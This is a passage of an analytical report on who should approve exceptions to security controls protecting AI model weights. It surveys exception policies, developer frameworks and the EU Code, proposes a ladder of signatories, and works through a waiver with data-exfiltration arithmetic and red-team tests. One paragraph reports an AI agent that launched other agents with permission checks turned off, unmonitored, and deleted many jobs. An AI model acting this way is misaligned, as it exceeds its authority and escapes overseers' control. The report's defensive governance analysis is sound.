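The policies require largely the same basic information in a request: the rule in question, the systems affected, the risk, the planned safeguards and how long the exception should last. Nebraska also makes requesters list the alternatives and explain why each isn't feasible, and it refuses the exception if a feasible alternative exists. UT Austin is more lenient and accepts "lack of resources" as a ground. But it asks for a date to review progress towards compliance and, if the risk is significant, for measures of whether the safeguards are working.

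A form in the *Information Security Standard* from VITA, Virginia's state technology agency, has separate boxes for the original risk, the compensating controls, and the residual risk after those controls. The separate boxes are useful because a requester given a single box for risk can describe the danger either before or after the safeguards, and the approver may not know which one they are accepting.

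GitLab has another procedure, the *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process*, for exceptions to particular policies. A request goes to the requester's department head or the people who maintain the policy. The team that owns the policy then reviews the request, and the policy owner decides. Each approval must include recommended compensating controls, and staff log the exception centrally.

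#### How long an exception lasts

One year is a common maximum for a security exception. VITA's *IT Security Exception and Exemptions Policy* sets that limit in Virginia, and KISO, the Kansas state security office, uses the same limit. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Standards & Exception Process* allows two years. The Arizona Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Acceptance Form* (2023) allows three, with a notice at least every year, but the state's chief information officer can revoke the acceptance at any time.

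The maximum length of an exception matters less if renewal is a formality. A one-year exception that renews automatically would give less protection than a two-year exception that must be justified again. Kansas requires a new risk assessment and a justification for every extension, and the Indiana Office of Technology's *Exceptions Management Policy* forbids automatic renewal. GitLab requires a new, approved request to extend a policy exception.

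Nebraska also gives people a reason to request an exception. Its insurance, including cyber insurance, covers only systems that comply with university policy or have an approved exception, so a department that hides a gap risks losing coverage. Few of the other rules discussed here give engineers a similar reason to report a problem when their request for an exception might be refused.

### Who advises and who accepts

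Security staff usually describe the risk and recommend safeguards, and the manager who benefits from the activity decides whether to accept the remaining risk. ISO 27001 allows this arrangement through its risk owners, and GitLab's procedure follows it closely. At GitLab, the risk owner is usually a senior manager or director three levels below the chief executive, who decides whether to accept the risk or fix it. The security risk team keeps the risk register and tracks the work.

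The main argument for having the manager accept the risk, rather than security staff, is that the manager can weigh the risk against the disruption a fix would cause. A security officer knows how an attacker might get in, but may have little idea what closing the cluster for a month would do to a research project. The manager knows that and usually controls the people and money needed for a repair. If security staff accepted the risk, the manager would benefit from continuing the work without being responsible for the danger, and would have less reason to pay for a fix. Security staff may also find it easier to report that the risk has grown if they don't have to defend an earlier decision to accept it.

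But the manager, like a federal mission owner who signs for a system, has an interest in approving the exception, and may have moved to another job before any theft happens. The manager may also not understand the technical risk well enough to make an informed decision. Virginia's form has the head of an agency accept "any and all associated risks as being reasonable under the circumstances", which a person can sign without having understood the boxes above it.

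Virginia requires two decisions to grant an exception. After the agency head accepts the risk, the state's chief information security officer (CISO) approves or denies the request. At UC San Diego, the CISO reviews the request first. If the CISO approves it, it goes to the head of the unit that wants the exception. In both places, the manager has to take responsibility and the CISO can refuse the request. Requiring both approvals is slower than letting either person decide alone, and a cautious CISO could block useful work, so there has to be a way to appeal.

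An appeal can undo the protection provided by the original review, depending on who hears it. At GitLab, a business team that disagrees with a decision on an exception can appeal to the legal department, which writes an opinion on the risks to the company. The chief executive and chief financial officer then make the final decision. They have the authority to weigh the whole company's interests, but the procedure doesn't require a new opinion from the security team.

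At UC San Diego, the unit head's approval is enough if the remaining risk stays within the unit. A more senior executive must also approve if the risk exceeds $100,000 or if people or university functions outside the unit remain at risk. The condition about risk outside the unit is more useful for model weights, because a theft can hurt people far outside the research team. Under a similar rule, a gap that made weights easier to steal would need the senior executive's approval, however low its estimated cost to the company.

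Having security staff advise while someone else accepts the risk therefore works best when that person would also suffer most of the loss. Weight theft doesn't fit that condition well, and the stronger policies for that kind of risk give security staff a veto and send the decision to more senior managers.

### The certificates AI developers hold

Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise ISO 27001 certificates. The other two regimes have much less bearing on model weights. PCI DSS covers payment card data, so an assessment of a developer's billing systems wouldn't normally include a research cluster. New York's regulation applies to companies with a state financial licence, which a developer doesn't need to build models. Those companies certify their own compliance.

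An ISO 27001 certificate means that an auditor found that the company's security management system met the standard, not that every control works. ISO/IEC describes the standard as a way to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements". A company can meet the standard with an open exception, as long as it has assessed the risk and the risk's owner has accepted the remaining risk. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one had three open exceptions and the other had three hundred.

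The certificate may not cover the relevant systems either, because each company sets the boundaries of its own management system. GitLab's *Information Security and Artificial Intelligence Management System* limits its security system to the production resources that directly support two of its hosted services. This boundary is sensible for customers who want to know whether their data is safe in those services. If an AI developer drew a similar boundary around its chatbot and paid API, its research cluster would fall outside it, even if the cluster stored the same model weights.

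A customer who obtained the Statement of Applicability would learn more, but still might not find the gap. In it, the company has to state whether it has implemented each necessary control. A developer that requires two-person approval in its data centres, except for one cluster, might well mark that control as implemented. The exception would be in the risk register, which companies have good reason to keep private. GitLab publishes a blank template of its register but keeps the real one internal, because a complete list of its weaknesses would be too sensitive to share.

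## Deciding who at an AI developer may accept the risk of stolen weights

AI developers keep their lists of exceptions private, but Anthropic has confirmed that it had some. In its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, Anthropic said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" and planned better visibility of metrics for "the timely resolution of exceptions". An exception usually has somebody's permission, while a bypass is a way around a control and may have nobody's. The metrics suggest that Anthropic already expected exceptions to end and was measuring how long they lasted. It had just introduced more than 100 new controls, which probably didn't all work everywhere from the first day. Anthropic didn't explain who approves an exception.

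The question was still open in 2026. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks of its models, lists ten notable controls on model weights, including a rule that a second employee must approve access. Anthropic redacted part of the footnote to that rule for public safety. In the August edition, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary posted on the security blog ai.rud.is. A caveat may describe a technical limit rather than an exception, but a reader can't tell whether two-person approval applies on every system that holds weights.

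Gaps can also open without anyone accepting them. ai.rud.is describes an incident from the August report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and none of this was monitored. Staff found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Somebody at Anthropic has presumably decided that work on those clusters can continue in the meantime, but the public doesn't know who.

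A longer failure involved filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes this to an "internal use" flag on the traffic. The flag also stopped the system from logging what the filters would have caught. No weights were involved, but a weight-security exception could spread the same way if nobody had to list the systems it covered and sign for them.

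### The Executive Risk Council

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for a body that might have made these decisions. An "Executive Risk Council", sponsored by executive leadership, would oversee security programmes (Anthropic, 2026). The company would also follow an approach aligned with ISO 27001 and periodically review whether its security programme met its legal, contractual and internal policy obligations.

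It isn't clear whether the council exists. Anthropic called the plans non-binding, although it said many of the measures were already in place. It didn't mention the council when it described its new security measures in May 2025, and the council doesn't appear in the current version of its safety framework. Many companies have internal committees they never write about, so this is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the idea.

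Even if the council meets, it may not approve exceptions. The plan gave it oversight of the programme, which could mean reading a quarterly list of exceptions that other people have granted. A council that followed ISO 27001 closely might let risk owners sign exceptions and step in only when they disagreed. Anthropic could clear this up without revealing any weakness by publishing who sits on the council and which decisions go to it.

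### What Anthropic's policy settles

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. The policy divides authority among the CEO, the board, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, and the trust is an outside body meant to hold the company to its mission.

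| Decision | Who makes it | Who else takes part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a Risk Report and the development or deployment plans that follow from it | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive the decision afterwards |
| Approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument (that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create) | CEO, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust | |
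| Interpret the policy in a doubtful case | Responsible Scaling Officer | |
| Change the policy | Board, on a proposal from the CEO and the officer | The board consults the Trust |
| Let one system run without a required security control | Not stated | Anthropic tracks and reports noteworthy deviations |

The last row is the relevant one for the hypothetical research cluster. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with those described in a Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy departures. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. So somebody has to notice that the cluster departs from the two-person rule, but the policy doesn't give anyone the job of permitting that departure.

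The Responsible Scaling Officer might approve the exception, since the officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and makes judgment calls about the policy, and a broad reading of those duties would cover the cluster. The CEO and the officer could also be said to accept the gap when they approve the next Risk Report. But Anthropic publishes these reports only every three to six months, and each covers the company's position up to 30 days before publication, so a two-month exception could begin and end between reports. Anthropic has an ISO 27001 certificate, so it should already have risk owners who accept residual risks, and they are probably the most likely people to approve exceptions, though the policy doesn't set a minimum seniority for them.

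Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) came closer to settling this. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company couldn't put in place immediately, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim compensating controls that gave the same level of assurance. They then had to share their plan with the board and the Trust. The rule covered a whole standard rather than a single control on a single cluster, but an employee could reasonably have inferred from it who had to sign. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version has no such clause.

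#### Accepting a risk by changing the policy

A developer can also accept a risk by excluding it from its security standard. On May 14, 2025, shortly before it activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Every researcher on the hypothetical cluster would fit this definition.

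Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The misuse it feared required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions) was more likely than theft to give them that access. It also judged that the few employees who could steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. Readers can assess these arguments, which concern a whole class of attackers, but no comparable reasoning about individual exceptions is public.

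Because the standard already excludes dishonest researchers, whoever signs a waiver for the cluster would mainly be accepting the risk that an outsider takes over a researcher's account. Under the current rules, the board must approve changes to the policy, so the decision about a whole class of attackers is made at a suitably high level. The rules don't specify what level of approval a waiver for a single cluster needs.

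### OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that five other developers published in 2025 have a similar gap. They cover decisions about models, such as whether to release one, and treat security as one factor to consider in those decisions.

| Developer and document | Who decides | Who advises or oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | The CEO or someone the CEO designates | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; a board committee oversees, and the board can reverse the decision |
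| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) | A corporate governance body, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, approves the response when a model nears a dangerous capability | The AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | A leadership team approves a release or asks for more safeguards | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed |
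| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Staff who assess the model and recommend a decision |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Risk owners take charge of areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | |

OpenAI's document is the most useful here because it expressly lists accepting residual risks among the decisions of the CEO or the CEO's designee. An engineer who found the gap on the research cluster would at least know that authority over residual risk starts with the CEO. But the CEO may designate anyone, including the executive who runs the research. Microsoft also allows delegates, but NIST doesn't let a federal authorizing official hand the final signature to a representative.

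Google's councils spread the decision over several people. A council can bring together more expertise than one executive has, and a single enthusiastic manager can't push a decision through. After a theft, though, each member could attribute the decision to the council rather than take responsibility for it. NIST avoids this by having one official sign, or several who are each accountable. At xAI, the cyberattack risk area covers people using its models to attack others, so its risk owner wouldn't necessarily be responsible for stolen weights. Theft could fall under any of the listed areas, depending on what the thief did with the weights.

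Developers revise these documents often, and a later version may allocate the decisions differently. They could add a rule about individual controls in a sentence or two.

### Responsibility under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The chapter asks developers to divide responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, into four roles:

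- **Oversight** of how the company assesses and reduces these risks, for example by a board committee.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or product.
- **Support and monitoring** by another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run those activities.
- **Assurance** that the process works, for example from internal auditors or outside ones.

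The research head therefore owns the risk, as under ISO 27001, while an executive with no stake in the research monitors the risk and can challenge the research head's judgment. A board committee oversees both. Developers also have to set their criteria for accepting systemic risks in advance, which should make it harder to call a risk acceptable just because the fix turns out to be expensive.

The Code still doesn't specify who can approve the exception for the cluster. A risk owner has to manage the risk, which could mean approving the exception or only preparing the case for someone else to decide. Under the Code, a developer could let the research head sign alone, as long as the other executive hears about it, or send every such decision to the CEO.

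### Comparing the candidates

Six people or bodies could plausibly sign the risk acceptance. A good signatory would understand the risk, have the power to stop the work, have little to gain from continuing it, and answer to somebody if the decision went wrong.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Power to stop work | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security chief | Best on attackers and controls | Often limited to access and infrastructure | May be excusing security's own unfinished work | Likely to take the blame for a breach |
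| Research head | Best on what the work needs | Full, within research | Strong, because delay costs the research head most | Mostly judged on research results |
| Safety officer | Best on what a thief could do with the model | Depends on the officer's written powers | Moderate, as an employee | Answers for the safety framework |
| CEO | Mostly second-hand | Full | Strong, because of revenue and competition | Answers to the board |
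| Board | Second-hand and occasional | Full but slow | Directors have duties to the company | Answers to shareholders and the courts |
| Outside trustee | Least, without good briefings | Depends on the trust's powers | Little financial interest | Unclear |

Among the people who might be given the decision, those who know most about the risk can rarely stop the work. The research head can stop it but has the strongest reason to let it continue. A security chief who made the decision could end up excusing their own department's delays, as a CISO can under New York's rule, so the chief is more useful as an adviser with power to object.

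The CEO has enough authority to accept the risk and can't claim that someone else made the decision. But the CEO hears about the cluster in a short summary, possibly in the same week as a product launch, and wants the launch to happen. A second signature from someone with different interests would help. Anthropic pairs the CEO with the Responsible Scaling Officer in this way, though how much protection this gives depends on who the officer is. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become the officer. A chief science officer understands the models very well and can probably get things done, but also has a stake in the research. The current policy doesn't cover who appoints the officer or who may dismiss them.

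Anthropic limits the officer's control over complaints. Staff can raise possible violations of the policy with at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and reports about the officer's conduct also go to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports. These rules help once someone suspects a violation, but staff might not suspect one when the officer has properly approved an exception.

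Letting a CEO waive the controls on weights without anyone else's approval would also leave an obvious gap in protection against insiders, even if the CEO never misused that power. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access. It expects this to require controls that stop even a CEO from getting around the company's rules on internal use.

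A board is better placed to limit how much theft risk the company may run than to judge a security gap in a single cluster. Directors meet a few times a year, and engineers might fix a conflict between the approval software and a debugging tool before the directors had learned what caused it. If the board has to approve every gap, managers will learn to describe gaps as something else. But the board can set the limit beforehand and hear the few cases that come close to it.

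Outside trustees have the weakest reason to favour the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Trust in July 2026, the company said that the Trust's members are independent of management and investors and hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026). Such trustees could judge whether the company's case for an exception sounded like an excuse, but they would depend on its staff for nearly all the technical facts. They also answer to nobody in particular, since the Trust appointed Bernanke itself and neither investors nor the public can vote a trustee out.

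### Can an executive accept a risk that falls on the public?

All of these comparisons assume that somebody connected with the company may accept the risk, which many people would dispute. Accepting a risk means agreeing to bear it. Executives can do this for shareholders, who chose to invest, elect the directors, and can often sell if they dislike the company's risks. People who might die in an attack planned with a stolen model have made no such choice. They don't know about the research cluster, and they can't refuse the waiver or avoid its effects. On this view, the executive can accept the risk of losses to the company, but nobody entitled to accept the rest of the risk, which is the largest part, has done so.

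Some rough arithmetic shows how large that part could be. In a passage that thezvi quotes from the August report, Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Take $200 billion as the figure, which puts the damage from the event itself at $20 trillion. Now suppose that the cluster's waiver adds a 1% chance of theft, and that one theft in 10,000 would lead to such an event. The waiver then adds a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 trillion, or $20 million in expected damage:

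0.01 × 0.0001 × $20,000,000,000,000 = $20,000,000

The two probabilities are invented, and the true ones could easily be a hundred times smaller or larger. But nearly all of this damage would fall on people outside the company, so a manager who counted only the company's own losses would leave out most of it.

Chemical plants and airlines impose risks on strangers without asking each of them for consent, but they work within limits that public authorities have set. A regulator decides how a plant must store a dangerous gas, inspectors visit, and people who are hurt can sue. US law has no close equivalent for a missing control on model weights. Lawsuits would also help less, because the damage from a pandemic would exceed what any company could pay, and the victims would first have to show that the attackers had used the stolen model. This comparison therefore supports regulating weight security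 rather than leaving the decision to executives.

Another reply is that the signature identifies the person who made the decision and must answer for the result, and was never meant to express the public's consent. If developers concluded that nobody was entitled to sign, they might stop recording such decisions, which wouldn't make the public any safer. This reply seems right, but it only explains why a developer should have a named signatory. It doesn't show that the signatory may accept any risk, however large.

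Developers also argue that the public benefits from their work. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial work. thezvi grants that some of Anthropic's claims have merit but answers that it "cannot be objective about this". Even if the world is better off because Anthropic exists, waiving a single control for the cluster only lets some researchers work more conveniently for a few months. The person who signs the waiver should compare the added risk with that benefit, not with everything good the company does.

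A developer might instead argue that other companies create much the same risk anyway. Anthropic is somewhat wary of this marginal-risk argument, since its policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report in which it plays a major role. It would be odd if a manager could approve an exception on that argument alone.

The last reply is that someone independent could accept the risk on the public's behalf, as federal officials do when they accept risks to "the Nation". A private company's closest equivalent is a trustee who holds no equity. Such trustees are a better choice than an executive with shares, but the public didn't choose them and may never learn what they decided. Anthropic itself writes that its safety recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate. Until such a body exists for weight security, an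 executive who accepts the risk of a serious gap is making a decision for other people without their consent.

Executives should still be able to sign some exceptions. Refusing every one would stop useful work over trivial gaps, and some of that work makes models safer. But the objection justifies two restrictions. The seniority of the signatory should depend on the possible harm to outsiders, not on the cost to the company. Above some level of harm, nobody at the company should be able to sign.

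### A proposed ladder of signatories

The ladder below is a proposal, and none of the frameworks discussed above contains one like it. The level of approval required depends on who could still steal the weights after the developer adds compensating controls, and on what they could do with the model. A "dangerous model" is one that could help somebody cause a catastrophe.

| Level | What remains possible | Who signs |
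| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | No attacker whom the developer has undertaken to stop has a workable route to the weights, or theft of this model would be only a commercial loss | The research head and the security chief |
| Serious | Somebody with trusted access could steal a dangerous model, but only by being physically present | The CEO and the safety officer, after written opinions from the research head and the security chief |
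| Severe | A capable outside group, such as a criminal syndicate, could steal a dangerous model remotely | The board, with the consent of outside trustees if the developer has them |
| Unacceptable | An opportunistic hacker could steal a dangerous model, there are signs that an intruder is already inside, or nobody can estimate the risk | Nobody. The developer removes the weights or cuts off access |

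If the research cluster held a dangerous model and had no compensating controls, its gap would be severe, because a criminal group that took over one researcher's account could copy the weights over the network. A tight cap on outgoing data would leave only theft by disk and lower the gap to serious. If the developer also added physical controls against that, it could reasonably treat the gap as minor. The research head would then have a good reason to pay for these controls, because each one would move the decision toward people who could make it quickly.

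The ladder is meant to treat the disk as a serious case even if a developer objects that its security standard excludes sophisticated insiders. The developer based that exclusion on a judgment about employees in general, when the two-person rule was supposed to apply to all of them. It needs to reconsider that judgment for a cluster without the rule.

People will try to keep their gaps on the lower levels. A research head who doesn't want to take a serious gap to the CEO may describe it as minor, especially when its severity depends on how well a compensating control works. The security team should therefore set the level, and the security chief should be able to raise any case by one level. The team also needs to assess all open gaps around the same weights together, because a missing approval rule and a broken alarm might each be minor but together would let a thief work unnoticed.

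Signatories at the serious and severe levels shouldn't be able to delegate the final decision, just as federal authorizing officials can't. This will sometimes cause delays. If the CEO is on a plane when someone finds the gap, the developer should cut off access to the weights until the CEO lands. That will frustrate researchers, but it gives everyone a reason to plan ahead. An emergency exception that let a deputy keep the cluster running for a few days would be convenient, but it would probably become routine.

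Small developers may not have a safety officer or outside trustees. An independent director could fill either role, although one who represents an investor would be a poor choice. If the founder is CEO, runs research and controls the board, the ladder offers little protection, because the founder's wishes decide the outcome at every level except the last.

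## Writing a waiver, with a worked example

Whoever drafts a waiver has eight things to do:

1. name the missing control and its source
2. state what is missing, and on which systems
3. say which attackers the gap helps
4. choose compensating controls and have somebody test them
5. estimate the residual risk as a range
6. set conditions, an end date and events that cancel the waiver
7. obtain the signature
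8. enter the waiver in the risk register.

The order matters because a drafter who picks compensating controls before working out which attackers the gap helps will tend to choose whatever is easiest to install. An executive who signs before the tests are done also can't know how much risk remains.

This example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. The research cluster can't enforce two-person approval for access to model weights, but the developer wants to keep using it for 90 days, from January 20 to April 20, 2027, while engineers get the approval software working. The cluster holds one dangerous model, which takes up one terabyte, and 40 researchers have accounts.

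### The control and its source

The first entry identifies the rule exactly. At US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), requesters enter the policy section number and copy out its wording on the *Waivers and Exceptions Request Form*. CMS has requesters quote the audit finding on its risk acceptance form.

Copying the rule word for word stops a requester from understating it. "Access control requirement" could refer to a rule about password length. The developer's rule is "Nobody may read or copy model weights until a second authorized person approves the request", and a signatory who reads that will see how much protection the cluster lacks.

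A developer can waive its own rules but not a law. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the NIST guidance on the four responses to risk, gives the hypothetical example of a manager who decides that keeping customers' pharmaceutical records on an unencrypted laptop is an acceptable low risk. The manager may be right about the risk, but privacy law still forbids storing the records that way.

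The two-person rule for the cluster comes from the developer's internal security standard and also appears in its published safety framework, so the drafter should list both.

### What is missing, and where

This entry should be specific enough for a stranger to check. "Two-person approval is partially implemented on research infrastructure" is true, but the signatory can't tell from it which machines are affected or what people can do on them. A better entry would be "On all 64 machines in the research cluster, anyone with a researcher account can open the weight files alone, because the approval software does not run there." Stating the number of machines also means nobody can later claim that the waiver covers a new cluster.

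The drafter should then look for other ways around the rule. For two-person approval of changes to security-related code, RAND warns of built-in overrides, direct access to files outside the usual tools, and flaws in the approval software. The cluster's known problem is direct access. If its administrators also have an override, the waiver has to mention it, or it will understate the gap the signatory is accepting.

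The entry also needs a reason. CMS asks requesters separately why they can't comply and how refusing the request would affect the agency's business. A requester can easily show that a repair is difficult without showing that the work has to continue in the meantime. On the cluster, the approval software breaks debugging tools that read small pieces of the weights thousands of times an hour. Without a waiver, three research projects would stop for about three months. However, the drafter asks around and learns that two of the projects can use a weaker model on other machines. Only 12 of the 40 researchers need the model on the cluster.

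Under the Arizona Department of Homeland Security's *Instructions for Risk Acceptance Form*, the system's business owner writes the justification and either a compensating control or a repair plan, one of which is needed for full approval. This sensibly gives most of the work to the person who wants the waiver. The security team should write the entries on attackers and residual risk, since the requester has a reason to understate them.

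### Which attackers the gap helps

The gap doesn't help someone attacking the main data centres, where two-person approval still works. "Malicious actors" would therefore be a weak entry, since it covers everyone and doesn't help anyone choose safeguards. The drafter could instead write: "An outside group that takes over one researcher's account could copy the weights over the network. A dishonest researcher could do the same or carry the weights out on a disk."

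The drafter can use RAND's study to decide how capable these attackers are. It sorts attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, which correspond to its five security levels. Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees both belong to OC3. The study also lists 38 methods of attack and scores how feasible each one is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The drafter can pick out the methods that the gap makes easier, such as using stolen login details, and check which classes could carry them out.

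Each score describes a single attempt by the most capable attackers in the class against an average technology company with only basic security, so it is not the developer's own risk of theft. A developer with better defences should do better. But if many groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score for a single attempt indicates.

### Compensating controls and their tests

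Extra security training for the researchers would be a poor compensating control for the cluster, because it does nothing about an intruder who already controls an account. Quinn and colleagues give a better example, an alarm that alerts people nearby when someone bypasses a server room's lock through the emergency exit.

The developer considers moving the work to an isolated room, one of the options RAND suggests. Engineers there could use the weights freely on computers with no outside connections, as long as nobody brought storage devices in or out. This would deal with both network theft and disks, but the room would take four months to build and the waiver is for three. The developer chooses these controls instead:

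- It closes 28 of the 40 accounts, leaving the 12 researchers who need the model.
- It limits all data leaving the cluster to 25 megabytes a day.
- Security staff check every working day who has opened the weight files.

Closing accounts takes almost no effort and leaves fewer for an intruder to take over. RAND's benchmark for SL3 would allow up to 100 people flexible access behind an output limit, so allowing only 12 is strict. The daily check could catch a theft that the data limit had stretched over months, but it couldn't undo one that took an hour.

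#### What a limit on outgoing data buys

The time to copy a model is its size divided by the connection's speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (100 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
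| 25 megabytes a day | 110 years | 11 years |

The reduced copy is a tenth of the full size, the ratio RAND advises assuming. RAND notes that a model can still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. If the original used 16 bits per weight, these two reductions together would shrink one terabyte to about 63 gigabytes.

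A limit of 10 megabits per second stretches a theft from a couple of hours to nine days, but a thief with a reduced copy could start on Friday evening and finish before anyone checked the logs on Monday. The limit gives somebody time to notice the theft, so its value depends on the monitoring. Anthropic describes combining the two, with security systems that block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

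At 25 megabytes a day, the developer depends much less on noticing a theft, because only 2.25 gigabytes could leave during the waiver. Over a year the total would be about 9 gigabytes, or 0.9% of the model, which is within the 1% a year that RAND gives as an example for SL3. RAND doubts that a thief could do much with 1% of the weights, though it says this could change.

The limit has to apply at the edge of the cluster and cover backups, logs and transfers to other company machines. If it applied only to the company's internet link, an intruder could copy the weights from the cluster to an office computer and take them from there. A cluster administrator shouldn't be able to switch the limit off. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce it on every continuous connection, for example with cables that can't carry much data.

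Limiting each researcher's output isn't enough, because a thief may control several accounts. RAND suggests a developer could allow each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, for up to 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need more than eight years to remove the reduced copy, but a thief with all 50 could do it in two months. The cluster's 25-megabyte limit is therefore a total for all 12 researchers.

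Twelve people can probably share 25 megabytes a day if they take out text, figures and small charts and leave the raw data on the cluster, but they may strongly dislike the limit. RAND reports a "heated debate" among the experts it consulted. Some called output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The developer should try the limit for a week before relying on it, because researchers who can't work under it will ask for exemptions, and each exemption creates a route for the weights to leave the cluster. Anthropic found that setting up even preliminary limits was useful because it forced the company to understand how data was leaving its systems.

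#### Testing before anyone signs

A waiver shouldn't rely on a compensating control that nobody has tested. Quinn and colleagues want a competent assessor to confirm that controls work as intended, and the assessor shouldn't be the engineer who installed them. According to NIST, a system owner in a federal authorization who disagrees with the assessor can add a rebuttal to the report but can't change the original findings. A developer could easily adopt the same rule.

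RAND recommends two tests of whether weights can get out of systems at SL4. In one, software inside the protected system keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. In the other, people start at the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get information out. Both would suit the cluster, even though its gap is at SL3.

The developer gives two testers a researcher's login, a dummy file as large as the model, and two weeks. The limit holds on ordinary connections, but the nightly backup bypasses it, and 40 gigabytes of the dummy file leave before anyone notices. Engineers put the backup behind the limit, and the testers fail on their second attempt. One of them then copies the file to a spare drive in one of the machines, removes the drive and carries it out of the building.

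A locked cage around the machines would make theft by disk much harder, but it can't be ready before May. Until then, the developer posts a guard who records every visit to the machine room. The guard might deter a nervous thief but wouldn't reliably stop a determined one, so the signatory has to know that theft by disk remains possible.

### The residual risk as a range

The security team estimates that the yearly chance of someone stealing the weights from the cluster is 1.0% with two-person approval, 3.0% without it, and 1.5% with the compensating controls instead.

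The signatory needs all three figures. The compensating controls reduce the risk from 3.0% to 1.5%, and the signatory accepts the extra risk between 1.0% and 1.5%. If the drafter gave only the first comparison, the waiver could look like an improvement in security.

The 1.5% comes from a method that Quinn and colleagues suggest for estimating the cost of a response to a risk, though it works for likelihoods too. The team makes an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic estimate, and counts the most likely one four times. At best, the compensating controls fully replace the missing rule and the chance stays at 1.0%. At worst they achieve nothing and it is 3.0%. The team thinks 1.25% is most likely:

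(1.0 + 4 × 1.25 + 3.0) ÷ 6 = 1.5

The waiver lasts for 90 days, so it adds only part of the yearly difference:

(1.5 − 1.0) × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.12 percentage points

If the compensating controls had no effect, the waiver would add about 0.49 percentage points. The drafter should therefore write "about 0.12 percentage points, and possibly as much as 0.5", since 0.12 alone suggests far more precision than the team has. A rating of "medium" would be worse, because two readers could interpret it quite differently. Even the range up to 0.5 is probably too narrow, because it treats the 1.0% and 3.0% figures as known.

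Many risk records then give an expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by cost. Quinn and colleagues use the example of a computer with a 75% chance of being stolen from a reception area. The loss would be $2,000, so the expected loss is $1,500, which the owner accepts. This calculation works for a computer but not for stolen weights, so for the cluster the drafter should describe in words, next to the probability, what a thief could do with the model.

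### Conditions, an end date and cancelling events

The conditions turn the assumptions behind the estimate into obligations. The 1.5% estimate assumes 12 accounts, a working limit on outgoing data, a daily check and a guard, so the waiver has to require all of them. "Appropriate monitoring will remain in place" would be a weak condition, because nobody could show that the research team had broken it.

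The end date should come from the repair plan. Engineers expect to adapt the approval software by March 31 and finish testing it by April 13, and the developer adds a week in case of delays. "Until the software upgrade is complete" sets no date, and a routine 12-month term would let the engineers put the work off until autumn.

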